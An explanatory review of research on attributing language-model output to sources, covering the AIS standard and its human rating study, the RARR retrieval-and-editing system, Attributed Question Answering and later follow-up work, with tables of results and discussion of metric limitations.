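# Google's research on attributing generated text to sources: AIS, RARR and Attributed Question Answering

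## 2021: A definition of support by a source

In research on language models, attribution means using an identified source to support a statement that a model has generated. If a chatbot gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened and cites an encyclopedia paragraph, a reader can check the paragraph. An attributed statement can still be false, since the paragraph may be wrong.

Between December 2021 and December 2022, researchers working mostly at Google wrote three papers on this kind of support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS, and reports the results of people applying it to the output of several models. The first version appeared in December 2021, and *Computational Linguistics* published the final one two years later. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues,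 2022), from October 2022, presents a system that looks for sources after a model has finished writing and then edits the text to agree with them. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), from December 2022, scores answers together with the passages offered to support them.

All three papers start from the problem that language models write fluently whether or not any document supports what they write. One remedy is retrieval, a search step that fetches documents from the web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval helps, but it does not guarantee support. As Gao and colleagues pointed out, earlier researchers had found retrieval-augmented models adding information that the documents lacked, ignoring the documents altogether, and even contradicting them. Some of this behavior is useful, because a model that sometimes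 ignores its documents does better when the search returns bad ones. A system can therefore get better at answering questions without getting better at attribution, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

Judging whether a source supports a statement resembles natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another. For example, "The subway opened in 1904" entails "the subway opened before 1910" but not "the subway opened in late 1904." The two later papers use an NLI model to estimate AIS automatically, and they call this estimate AutoAIS. Rashkin and colleagues thought NLI models were a reasonable starting point for output that copies its source closely. They had less confidence in them for freely worded output or long sources, and they relied on human raters.

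Human raters had judged generated text for decades, though, and the results were hard to compare. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers from the main conferences on language generation between 2000 and 2019. These papers contained 478 evaluations of some aspect of quality, under 204 names. Howcroft's team grouped the names by what the researchers had apparently measured and arrived at 71 criteria. The papers did not define the criterion in 279 of the evaluations, and in 311 they omitted the question that raters had answered. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, concluded that it was generally unclear which evaluations were comparable.

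Those counts cover every kind of quality, from grammar to usefulness, but work on unsupported statements was in a similar state. Rashkin and colleagues compared four earlier studies. Raters had marked phrases in one, marked sentences in two, and judged whole outputs in the fourth. The four groups had used different statistics for rater agreement, and only two had released their full rating instructions.

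### The definition

AIS applies to a sentence in a context. The context has two parts, the earlier sentences of the conversation (if there are any) and the time of speaking. A sentence is attributable to identified sources if four conditions hold:

1. Along with the sentence, the system supplies a set of parts *P* of some corpus *K*. If *K* is Wikipedia, *P* might be two of its paragraphs.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context, which means that a reader can tell what would have to be the case for it to be true.
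3. The explicature of the sentence is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, ..." followed by the explicature.

An explicature is a rewritten sentence that keeps its meaning without the preceding conversation. Let *c* = (*c*ₗ, *t*) be the context, with *c*ₗ the earlier sentences and *t* the time, and let *c̄* be the same context with *c*ₗ empty. The explicatures of a sentence *s*, written *E*(*c*, *s*), are the sentences that a reader can interpret in *c̄* and that have the same truth conditions there as *s* has in *c*. There are usually several, because the same proposition can be worded in different ways, but they are equivalent, so any one will do. If the meaning of *s* is unclear, *E*(*c*, *s*) is empty and the sentence fails the second condition. The definition keeps the time because a statement such as "the soap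 opera has 56 seasons" may be true one year and false the next.

The paper's running example is a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks for Harrison's first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." A fact-checker who saw only this reply could not check it, because they would not know who "he" is or when he was 25. Its explicature, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released," can be checked against a source. The fragment "25 years old" would have the same explicature, so answering in a full sentence neither helps nor hurts a system.

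Suppose the system supplies a passage that dates Harrison's birth to February 1943 and the album's release to November 1968 but doesn't state his age. A hearer can subtract one date from the other and affirm that, according to the passage, Harrison was 25 at the release, so the reply meets the standard. If the passage gave only the years, Harrison could have been 24 or 25, and the same reply would fail even though it is true.

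In a longer version of the example, the system adds, "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles." This sentence's explicature replaces "it" with *Wonderwall Music*. The sentence also needs separate support, which the two dates do not provide.

Other replies fail before anyone checks them against a source. If the system answers the question about Harrison's age with a remark about "the band," the reply fails because no earlier sentence identifies the band. "It was 25" fails because "it" is the wrong pronoun for a person and the number could refer to almost anything. If the system asks whether the user has heard the album, the explicature is clear enough but is a question, so it fails the third condition. Rashkin and colleagues left questions to later work and also excluded commands.

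The weak point of the definition is the generic hearer, whom nobody can consult. Real readers differ in what they know and how much they will infer. One reader takes "Adams" in a passage about law practice in Worcester to be John Adams, while another wants the first name stated. The paper acknowledges that the phrase "a chosen level of confidence" leaves the threshold to whoever uses the standard. The definition does specify that a rater should compare the explicature with the supplied source.

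### How people rate an output

Raters answer two yes-or-no questions and never see the formal notation. They first see the output and any preceding conversation, without the source, and decide whether all of the information in the output is interpretable. The source appears only if they answer yes, and they then decide whether it fully supports all of that information.

Hiding the source matters because a rater who can see it tends to use it, without noticing, to work out what an unclear pronoun in the system's output refers to. In their trials, Rashkin and colleagues found that raters judged interpretability strictly only when they could not yet see the source.

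To judge support, raters try putting the words "according to the document" before the output. They also consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a rule of thumb from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR. In one example from the guidelines, a document confirms that the New York subway opened in 1904, the system's answer is "late 1904," and the correct rating is "not fully attributable." Raters do not judge whether the source is trustworthy or whether the output answers the question. They can also flag an item as unratable if, for instance, the text is corrupted or understanding the source takes specialist knowledge.

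Raters judge the output as a whole, and one unsupported detail is enough to fail it. If the Harrison reply includes the claim about the Beatles and the source has only the two dates, the reply fails even though the age is correct. Judging the whole output is simpler, and it can also catch errors that a rater checking each sentence separately could miss. Two sentences can each agree with a news article and still mislead when a summarizer puts them next to each other, because the order of events has changed or a pronoun now refers to the wrong person.

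Five people from a group of nine paid full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, judged each example. The annotators were native speakers of Indian English without a background in linguistics, and they trained for the task in stages. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, they had to justify every rating in writing, and the researchers used the justifications to find common errors and revise the instructions. With practice, the average time per item on conversational questions fell from 137 seconds at the start of regular work to 73 seconds at the end, when news summaries still took about 264 seconds each.

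### What the ratings showed

Rashkin and colleagues tested the procedure on four datasets, with 200 outputs from each model. QReCC consists of conversations in which a user asks a series of questions, and the model receives a passage that contains the answer. Wizard of Wikipedia consists of looser chat, with one Wikipedia sentence as the source. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with summaries. In ToTTo, the model writes a sentence describing highlighted cells of a table. Annotators also rated each dataset's human-written reference texts, which models normally learn from and are compared with.

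"Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models" reports two figures per model: the share of outputs that a majority of raters found interpretable, and the AIS score, which is the share *of those interpretable outputs* that a majority found fully supported. Multiplying the two gives the share of all rated outputs that pass both stages, which can be much lower than the AIS score.

| Dataset | Text | Interpretable (%) | AIS, of interpretable (%) | Both, of all rated (%) |
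|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | T5-small, no fine-tuning, with document | 43.0 | 82.6 | 35.5 |
| QReCC | T5-small, fine-tuned, without document | 57.8 | 25.2 | 14.6 |
| QReCC | T5-small, fine-tuned, with document | 99.0 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| QReCC | Human reference | 99.0 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5, fine-tuned | 98.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 with controls for faithfulness | 99.5 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
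| Wizard of Wikipedia | Human reference | 100.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | MatchSum (copies sentences) | 90.0 | 99.4 | 89.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BigBird (writes freely) | 90.0 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Human reference | 86.0 | 54.1 | 46.5 |
| ToTTo | T5-base | 91.1 | 86.6 | 78.9 |
| ToTTo | Human reference | 83.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |

T5, which appears in several rows, is a Google language model that comes in different sizes. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task. The QReCC rows include a check on the measure itself. The researchers had raters compare the output of two versions of T5-small with the document, one that could read the document and one that could not. The first scored 87.9% and the second 25.2%, whereas the scores should have been close if raters were simply rewarding plausible text. Only 57.8% of the outputs written without the document were interpretable,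 so about 15% of all of them (57.8% × 25.2%) passed both stages. In one failure, the model was asked for another album by the Verve and repeated a sentence from earlier in the conversation. It sounded informative, but all five raters marked it as unsupported. The 25.2% does not measure how often the model was right, because a true answer also fails if the chosen passage does not contain it.

The untuned T5-small has an AIS score of 82.6%, close to that of the fine-tuned model, but more than half of its outputs never reached the second stage. One therefore has to read the two figures together.

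On CNN/DailyMail, models that copied more from the article scored higher. MatchSum, which assembles its summaries from sentences of the article, reached 99.4%, and a hybrid system that can copy words or generate them reached 97.8%. BigBird, which composes its own sentences, scored 87.2%. A valid measure would be expected to show this pattern, but it also means that a developer can get a high AIS score by building a model that quotes its source. On ToTTo, all five models scored between 85% and 89%, and their errors often came from misreading the tables. T5-base, for example, reported a baseball player's 1,562 hits as stolen bases.

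The most surprising result is that the human references scored low. On CNN/DailyMail, the references are bullet-point highlights that journalists wrote for their own articles. They sometimes refer to a photograph or headline that is missing from the dataset, or rely on what readers of the sports pages already know. One says that Blackpool is at the bottom of its league, which the article never mentions. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the crowdworkers who wrote the replies had a Wikipedia sentence to draw on but could also talk about themselves. When asked about Kentucky, one replied that their parents came from there, which is a good reply in a chat but isn't supported by any encyclopedia.

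Nobody had asked the human writers to stay within the source, but their unsupported statements are a problem for anyone who trains a model to imitate them. The ordinary T5 model fine-tuned on the Wizard of Wikipedia data scored 39.8%. Some of the same researchers had trained another version on that data with extra signals that marked how closely each reply followed its source, and it scored 92.4%. That version was built for faithfulness, so a high score was expected, but the size of the gap still suggests that much of the unsupported material in such systems comes from their training examples.

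### How far raters agree

The team measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For the question of support, alpha ranged from 0.69 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Any two raters gave the same answer about nine times in ten, which is good for a task with this much room for interpretation.

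Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the paper's co-authors rated 50 examples each from CNN/DailyMail and QReCC separately, then discussed them until they reached a consensus. Alpha between the annotators and this consensus was 0.61 for support on CNN/DailyMail and 0.54 on QReCC. Most disagreements came from vague wording in the source or the output, which the experts tended to judge more strictly than the annotators did. In a typical case, the annotators accepted a reply that John Mayer created a charity fund, but the experts did not, because the matching sentence in the document names the founder only as "Mayer."

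The annotators agreed with the experts 60% of the time on whether the news summaries were interpretable, which is no better than chance (alpha was −0.04). Rashkin and colleagues consider this tolerable because interpretability is only a filter. But the filter determines which summaries count toward the AIS score, so experts would have computed the CNN/DailyMail percentages over a somewhat different set of summaries.

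The team also tested whether their results depended on the design of the task. They had new, untrained raters judge 200 CNN/DailyMail summaries, including the 50 that the experts had rated, using four versions of the task. One group used the original design, another skipped the interpretability question, a third used a five-point scale instead of yes and no, and a fourth rated each sentence separately. The models ranked in the same order under all four versions. None of the three new versions differed significantly from the original in how often the majority verdict matched the experts, although the five-point scale did slightly better when only a full five counted as support. Rating by sentence took almost a minute longer per summary, and raters found it the hardest.

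This supports using the ratings to rank models, at least on one dataset where the systems differ in how much they copy, but it gives less reason to trust single verdicts. By the paper's counts, the majority judgment of untrained raters matched the experts on 27 of the 50 summaries with the original design, and on between 26 and 31 with the alternatives. The trained annotators had agreed with the experts about support considerably more often, so training probably matters more than the form of the question.

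In every version, raters said that reading the source was the slowest part. They could quickly find the matching lines when a summary copied the article, but they had to read to the end to establish that something was missing. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) similarly describes AIS verdicts on whole documents as not useful for people, and instead checks whether each sentence of the source supports the answer. The definition of AIS already permits this because *P* can be a single sentence, as it was on Wizard of Wikipedia. For the news articles, raters had to find the supporting lines themselves.

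## October 2022: Finding sources for finished text and revising it

A rater can apply AIS only if a system supplies a source, and most language models in 2022 supplied none. Gao and colleagues built RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) to find sources for text that a model has already written, which researchers call post-hoc attribution. RARR takes the text and returns a revised version with at most five source passages from the web. Because it needs only the text, it works with any model, including those that developers cannot retrain.

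### How RARR works

Most of RARR consists of prompts to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a handful of worked examples of one subtask, followed by the new text. One of the examples, which the researchers wrote by hand, is a short text about the nose. It describes the nose as switching back and forth between nostrils, about every 45 minutes during sleep, to prevent a buildup of mucus. The procedure has seven steps:

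1. PaLM writes questions that together cover everything in the text that needs checking, such as how often the nostrils switch. RARR runs this step three times and pools the questions, which makes them more varied and complete.
2. RARR sends each question to Google Search and takes five web pages.
3. It cuts the pages into overlapping passages of four sentences. A smaller model scores how relevant each passage is to the question, and RARR keeps the best one. In the example, this is an article that puts the average at about two hours.
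4. PaLM writes out the answer that the text implies and the answer that the source passage implies, then judges whether they agree. Here they don't.
5. If the answers disagree, PaLM names the part of the text that is wrong and rewrites the text with as few changes as possible, so "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours." If they agree, the text stays as it is.
6. RARR rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text.
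7. After going through all the questions, RARR chooses up to five source passages to show the reader.

Steps 4 to 6 deal with one source passage at a time and start from the latest version of the text, so an early mistake can carry over into later edits.

For the last step, let *q*₁, ..., *q*ₙ be the questions and *R*(*q*, *e*) the relevance of source passage *e* to question *q*. RARR tries every set *A* of at most five passages and keeps the one with the highest value of

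Cover(*A*) = Σᵢ max*ₑ* *R*(*q*ᵢ, *e*),

where the maximum runs over the passages in *A*. This favors a set that bears on all the questions over five passages about the same point. It does not guarantee support, because a passage can be highly relevant to a question and still fail to back up the text.

The agreement test is also looser than AIS. The revised sentence about the nose reads, "When you sleep, you switch about every 2 hours," but the article gives an overall average and doesn't mention sleep. RARR makes no further edits because the text and the article agree on how often the nostrils switch, but a strict rater could still mark the sentence as unsupported.

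### Measuring support sentence by sentence

Gao and colleagues had raters judge each sentence separately and averaged the results, whereas Rashkin and colleagues had failed a whole output for one unsupported detail. A text with three supported sentences out of four scores 0.75 by the average and 0 under the earlier rule. Averaging gives a system credit for a partial repair, which makes sense for texts of several sentences. It also lets a system raise its score from 0.75 to 1 by deleting the unsupported sentence.

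During development, the team used an automatic estimate, AutoAIS. Let *y* be the revised text, with sentences *s*₁, ..., *s*ₙ, and let NLI(*e*, *s*) be the probability, as estimated by an NLI model, that source passage *e* entails sentence *s*. Then

AutoAIS(*y*, *A*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max*ₑ* NLI(*e*, *s*ᵢ).

Before this calculation, another model rewrites each sentence to stand alone, much like an explicature. Suppose a text has two sentences and two source passages. If the passages entail the first sentence with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and the second with 0.1 and 0.3, then AutoAIS is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

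Because the formula takes the best single passage for each sentence, it misses support that is spread over several passages. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, which a reader can add up to confirm that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. If the times were in separate passages, no single passage would entail the total, and AutoAIS would be low. The statement should pass under the definition of AIS, which allows support from a set of parts, including arithmetic across them. RARR's human raters would also fail it, because their instructions required at least one passage to support the whole sentence by itself.

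### Why preservation matters

A system could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the text with a retrieved web page, because the page would support itself. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured preservation, or how much of the original text and its intent remains after revision.

Raters judged whether the intent of the revision was very similar, somewhat similar or not at all similar to that of the original. The intent score is 1 for "very similar" and 0 for the other two ratings. Raters were told to ignore differences in factual detail and look at the type and amount of information. Two texts that give different budgets for Britain's National Health Service can count as very similar. A text about the number of elected members in one house of the Indian parliament is not at all similar to a text about the other house, even if the wording is almost the same.

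The team multiplied this by a measure of how little the wording changed:

1 − (edit distance / length of the original), or 0 if this is negative.

Edit distance is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" in a text of 170 characters takes seven such steps. If the change also leaves the intent intact, preservation is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96. The team combined attribution and preservation using their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

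### Results against two other editors

The researchers compared RARR with EFEC, a smaller model trained to correct factual errors, and with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that can search for information and rewrite its own replies. EFEC received the source passages that RARR had found, but LaMDA searched for its own, so its scores before editing differ from the other two systems' scores. The three test sets had 150 texts each: PaLM's answers to factual questions from Natural Questions, PaLM's chains of reasoning for yes-no questions from StrategyQA, and LaMDA's replies in QReCC conversations. The table gives the human judgments as scores out of 100.

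| Text | System | AIS before | AIS after | Intent kept | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Natural Questions | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| StrategyQA | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
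| StrategyQA | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| QReCC | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| QReCC | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

On Natural Questions, RARR raised AIS by 8 points with a preservation score of 83.1, for a harmonic mean of 2 × 43.4 × 83.1 / (43.4 + 83.1) = 57.0. EFEC raised AIS by 12.9 points but had a preservation score of only 10.4, so its harmonic mean is 2 × 48.3 × 10.4 / (48.3 + 10.4) = 17.1. RARR gained 7 points on the reasoning chains and 15.1 on dialogue. (Gao and colleagues put the largest gain at 13 points in their discussion, which doesn't match their own table.)

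EFEC often got its higher AIS by shortening the text. One original text stated in two sentences who headed an Indian pay commission, and that it began in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC reduced this to one sentence stating that the commission began in 2014, which is fully supported but leaves out most of the content. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept the rest. EFEC was trained on single sentences, which probably explains why it shortened texts, and LaMDA was not designed to preserve a text either. Gao and colleagues say they did not intend the comparison to establish RARR as the best method.

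The harmonic mean also rewards a system for leaving the text unchanged. With RARR's source passages attached and no edits, the answers to Natural Questions would have an AIS of 35.4 and perfect preservation, for a harmonic mean of 52.3. RARR's editing adds less than five points to that. The same calculation gives 39.4 for the reasoning chains and 23.3 for dialogue, so editing helped most on dialogue, but fewer than a third of the dialogue sentences had full support afterwards. When the researchers edited 30 of the answers to Natural Questions by hand until everything had support, preservation was still 88, so most of the changes RARR failed to make were small.

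How much preservation matters depends on the use. A chatbot can often replace one acceptable reply with another, but someone who asks for an essay to be edited wants the original essay preserved. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites the results on Natural Questions, recommends reporting both the newly supported claims and whether the supported substance of the original answer survived. The second measure is stricter than RARR's measure of intent, which ignores factual details and so cannot detect when an edit replaces a true statement with a false one.

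The human scores also come from a single run with one rater per text, whereas Rashkin and colleagues had used five. Differences as large as those between RARR and EFEC are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a point or two could easily be.

### Which parts of RARR matter

The team removed or replaced parts of the system and compared the AutoAIS scores. On Natural Questions, the full system raised AutoAIS from 45.6 to 54.9, while using the whole text as a single search query raised it only from 45.4 to 47.2. Searching with each sentence worked almost as well as searching with questions on that dataset, where PaLM's answers often read like Wikipedia, but it fell further behind when the researchers excluded Wikipedia from the search. On dialogue, sentence searches raised AutoAIS by 0.6 points, while questions raised it by 10.6.

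Without the agreement test, RARR revises the text to fit every source passage, including those that don't contradict it. One text said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The source passage said only that ships' ballast water is a major route for invasive marine species, but the editor replaced the currents with ballast water. Without the test, AutoAIS on Natural Questions reached only 50.6 and the wording changed more, but AutoAIS on the reasoning chains was slightly higher.

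The size of the editing model made a clear difference. AutoAIS on Natural Questions was 49.9 when the team used a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model for the whole procedure. The score was 54.6, almost the same as the full system's, when they used the smaller model only to write the questions. Replacing Google Search with Microsoft Bing changed the results by less than 1%.

### Where the editing fails

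RARR sometimes makes a correct text wrong. One text said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page promoting the series on MeTV, a rerun channel, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV but kept the dates. Preservation stays high because the edit changes only a few characters and a rater who ignores factual details would say that the intent is intact. A careful rater could still catch the error when judging support, because the page doesn't say the series aired on MeTV in those years.

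Another failure affects chains of reasoning. Asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five on his fingers, PaLM had written that he has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand. RARR found a source saying that he has four fingers on each hand and corrected the number, but it left the conclusion that one hand is enough, which no longer followed. This may partly explain why editing slightly reduced accuracy on StrategyQA, by up to 2.6% across the three systems, when PaLM answered the original yes-no questions from the revised texts. On Natural Questions, where each answer depends on a single fact, RARR's revisions improved accuracy by about 5%.

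The search fails more often when a statement is general. RARR was good at finding pages about a particular film, person or event. For "Video games require electricity," it found pages on related topics, because people rarely write down something so obvious. On long explanations from the ELI5 dataset, which answer questions from an online forum, AutoAIS rose only from 18.5 to 18.9. Many of these answers are opinions, and some rest on a false premise and need a complete rewrite, which RARR's limit on large edits prevents. On news summaries from the SummEval dataset, AutoAIS fell from 18.3 to 16.9. The summaries are often about little-known people, and a search for where "John Doe" lives can return a different John Doe. EFEC raised its score on these summaries from 17.9 to 34.6, but it did this by rewriting them to be about something else.

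When RARR finds no support for a claim, it usually leaves the claim in place. Some claims, such as "I agree," need no source, but others are inventions that a reader may trust more because the text now comes with sources. Gao and colleagues recommend showing readers which parts lack support. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) deletes unsupported claims instead. It breaks a text into single claims and estimates the probability that each is true from all the sources connected to it. It corrects claims with a probability below one half and removes those at exactly one half, where the sources don't settle the matter. Deletion gets rid of inventions, but it can also remove a true claim because the search failed. The experiments compare FactCorrector with two other correction systems, but not with RARR.

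Another limitation is that RARR requires a lot of computation, because it calls a very large model for every question and source passage. Gao and colleagues suggested training a smaller model to do this instead. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a later system, PURR, that does the editing with a small model.

### FIDES: searching for facts instead of questions

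*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps RARR's approach to editing but changes the search. Its system, FIDES, splits an answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with names. It then splits each sentence into single facts, uses those facts as search queries, and joins the passages found for each sentence into a single source text. For example, one sentence calls Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes because it is close to heavily populated areas. If one passage covers the danger and another covers the population, an NLI model can use both.

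Joining passages would solve only part of the problem with the film total. If a sentence listed the three running times, FIDES could look up each one and combine the results. But the statement that the trilogy runs 558 minutes is a single fact, so FIDES would probably search for the total and might never find the separate times.

The researchers ran their own version of RARR on 150 questions from each dataset. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, FIDES scored 68.1 on AutoAIS after editing and RARR scored 55.6. Most of this lead came from the search, since FIDES was already ahead by 66.5 to 50.8 before editing. Editing added 4.8 points for RARR and only 1.6 for FIDES. When FIDES searched with questions but still joined the passages, its score after editing fell to 56.4, about the same as RARR's.

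Searching for facts therefore explains nearly all of the lead on this dataset, but the advantage may be partly artificial. Gao and colleagues had warned that searching for a statement tends to find pages that repeat it. Such pages would raise the support score and leave less to correct, whether or not the statement is true. FIDES did return less irrelevant material. About 75% of its source text, by length, supported at least one sentence of the answer, compared with 51% for RARR.

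Sentence scores were again much higher than all-or-nothing scores. On StrategyQA, FIDES averaged 49.0 by sentence, but when the researchers scored each answer as a whole, only 16.8% had support.

Yan and colleagues also found that editing sometimes lowered the scores. They report rates of "abnormal editing" from 20% with Llama 3 to 43.75% with GPT-3.5, but they don't define the term. One of their tables uses it for whole combinations of models, so the rates may not refer to individual edits. They report no preservation scores, so it is unclear how much of the original answers survived.

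## December 2022: Scoring answers together with their sources

RARR repairs existing text. Bohnet and colleagues instead asked which kind of system produces well-supported answers from the start, and whether an automatic score could replace human raters when comparing systems. They chose the simple setting of short factual questions and expected progress there to carry over to longer text.

### The task

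Attributed Question Answering fixes a corpus *C* in advance, such as all the paragraphs of Wikipedia. A system *g* takes a question *x* and returns a pair, *g*(*x*) = (*a*, *c*), where *a* is a short answer and *c* points to one source passage in *C*. For example, when the question is about the order of Netflix's Marvel series, the answer lists six series, from *Daredevil* to *The Punisher*, and the pointer leads to a Wikipedia paragraph that gives their dates.

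Raters see the original question as context when they answer the two AIS questions about this pair, so a fragment such as "230 million years ago" is enough for an answer. A system's AIS score is the share of original questions for which most raters say yes to both AIS questions. Answers that raters cannot interpret count as failures here, whereas Rashkin and colleagues left them out of their AIS scores.

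The usual alternative is exact match, the share of answers identical to a stored reference answer. It is cheap, but many questions have more than one good answer, and Bohnet and colleagues found three ways in which it rejects answers that raters accept:

- The wording differs. The stored answer for the voice of Marge Simpson is "Julie Deborah Kavner," so "Julie Kavner" fails.
- The stored answer is out of date. It gives 2016 as Clemson's last national football championship, but the team won again in 2018.
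- The question has several valid answers. The stored answers for where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from are England and the East India Company. A system answered "China" and cited a passage that says so.

Storing more answers would help only partly, because each answer may also have many supporting passages. KILT, an earlier project that collected additional passages for these questions, raised the average number of passages per answer from 1 to only 1.57. If a system supplies a passage with its answer, raters only have to read it instead of searching for evidence themselves.

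### Three ways to build a system

The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and the passages came from a snapshot of Wikipedia taken in October 2021. Five raters judged each answer to 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The researchers built many systems of three types, and the best of each type worked as follows.

In the retrieve-then-read system, a search model called GTR finds 50 passages for the question and a second model reorders them. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters then writes an answer from the top passage alone, and the system cites that passage.

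The post-hoc retrieval system answers first and then looks for a source, as RARR does. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM receives 64 example questions with answers and then answers the new question without retrieved passages. GTR searches with the question and answer together as the query, and the system cites the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer.

The third type uses the language model as the retriever. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM to write an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page from memory. BM25, a standard formula for matching words, then picks a paragraph from that page.

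| System | Exact match (%) | AutoAIS (%) | AIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Language model as retriever | 50.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

Exact match ranks the systems in the reverse order of AIS. Retrieve-then-read scores 24 points higher on AIS than on exact match, so about a quarter of its answers were supported by their passage but differed from the reference answer. When PaLM acts as its own retriever, it scores higher on exact match than on AIS, so some of its answers matched the reference answer but came with a Wikipedia passage that did not support them.

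Retrieve-then-read's low exact match comes largely from reading a single passage. When T5 read all 50, exact match rose from 41.1 to 53.3. But AIS fell to 51.0 when the system still cited the top passage, presumably because the answer had often come from a different one. Citing the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer brought AIS back up to 63.3. This version beats both PaLM systems on both measures, and its AIS is close to the best system's 65.5, given standard errors of about 1.5 points. A system can therefore produce more matching answers with little loss in AIS, as long as it cites a passage that contains its answer.

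Retrieve-then-read used far smaller models but needed much more training data. The researchers trained both its search model and its answering model on the full Natural Questions training set. AIS fell from 65.5 to 53.8 when they used a version of GTR not tuned on these questions, and to 26.0 when they used BM25. The post-hoc system needs a very large model because it answers from memory. In earlier tests on Natural Questions, PaLM's exact match was 14.6% with 8 billion parameters and 39.6% with 540 billion.

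Post-hoc retrieval also works with very little training data. PaLM reached an AIS of 48.6 with 64 randomly chosen examples, BM25 retrieval and no fine-tuning, slightly above the score of the system that required fine-tuning PaLM. Choosing examples similar to each question and searching with GTR raised the score to 55.6.

### Can a model replace the raters?

For AutoAIS, Bohnet and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on NLI data. The model reads the question along with the answer, and the answer counts as supported if the probability of entailment is at least 0.5. RARR averages scores over sentences, but here each answer is a single statement, so no averaging is needed.

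Across systems, AutoAIS had a correlation of 0.96 with human AIS, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, compared with 0.45 for exact match. On single answers, its correlation with human ratings was much lower and varied from system to system. The researchers recommended AutoAIS for comparing systems during development and advised against relying on its scores for individual answers.

Both findings can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested a T5 model of the same kind and size on 230 answers from Attributed Question Answering, half of which were supported by their sources. The model wrongly accepted 7.8% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 7.0%. About one in seven of its judgments was wrong, but its estimate of the share of supported answers would have been off by less than one percentage point.

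The errors do not always cancel. On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions from an online forum, the same model wrongly accepted 1.2% and wrongly rejected 17.9%, which would put its estimate almost 17 points too low. An error that size would not change a ranking if it were the same for every system, but in the results of Bohnet and colleagues the error varied. AutoAIS was within a point of the raters for the best retrieve-then-read system and four to seven points too low for the post-hoc systems that used BM25. It scored one pair of post-hoc systems 8.6 points apart, while the raters' scores for the pair differed by only 2.5 points, not much more than sampling error.

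The NLI model made more errors on harder questions. In *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), specialists in 32 fields judged answers to questions they had written. When the model accepted a claim, the specialists usually agreed, but it also rejected many claims that they considered supported. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the T5 model was wrong on 45% of a balanced sample of *EXPERTQA* claims, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

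Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5 on seven datasets. In two thirds of them, the model missed or misread a detail. For instance, it accepted that a man "became a traitor" because the source described him as a party leader who had fallen out of favor. In another 27%, the raters had more information than the model, often a whole web page when the model received only an excerpt.

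### Choosing passages with AutoAIS

Bohnet and colleagues also used AutoAIS inside their systems. In place of the usual rule for choosing a passage, the system scored all 50 candidates with AutoAIS and cited the one with the highest score. This raised human AIS from 65.5 to 71.4 for retrieve-then-read and from 55.6 to 59.0 for post-hoc retrieval. (The first of these systems has the same exact match as the version that reads 50 passages, so that version's AIS of 63.3 may be the fairer starting point.)

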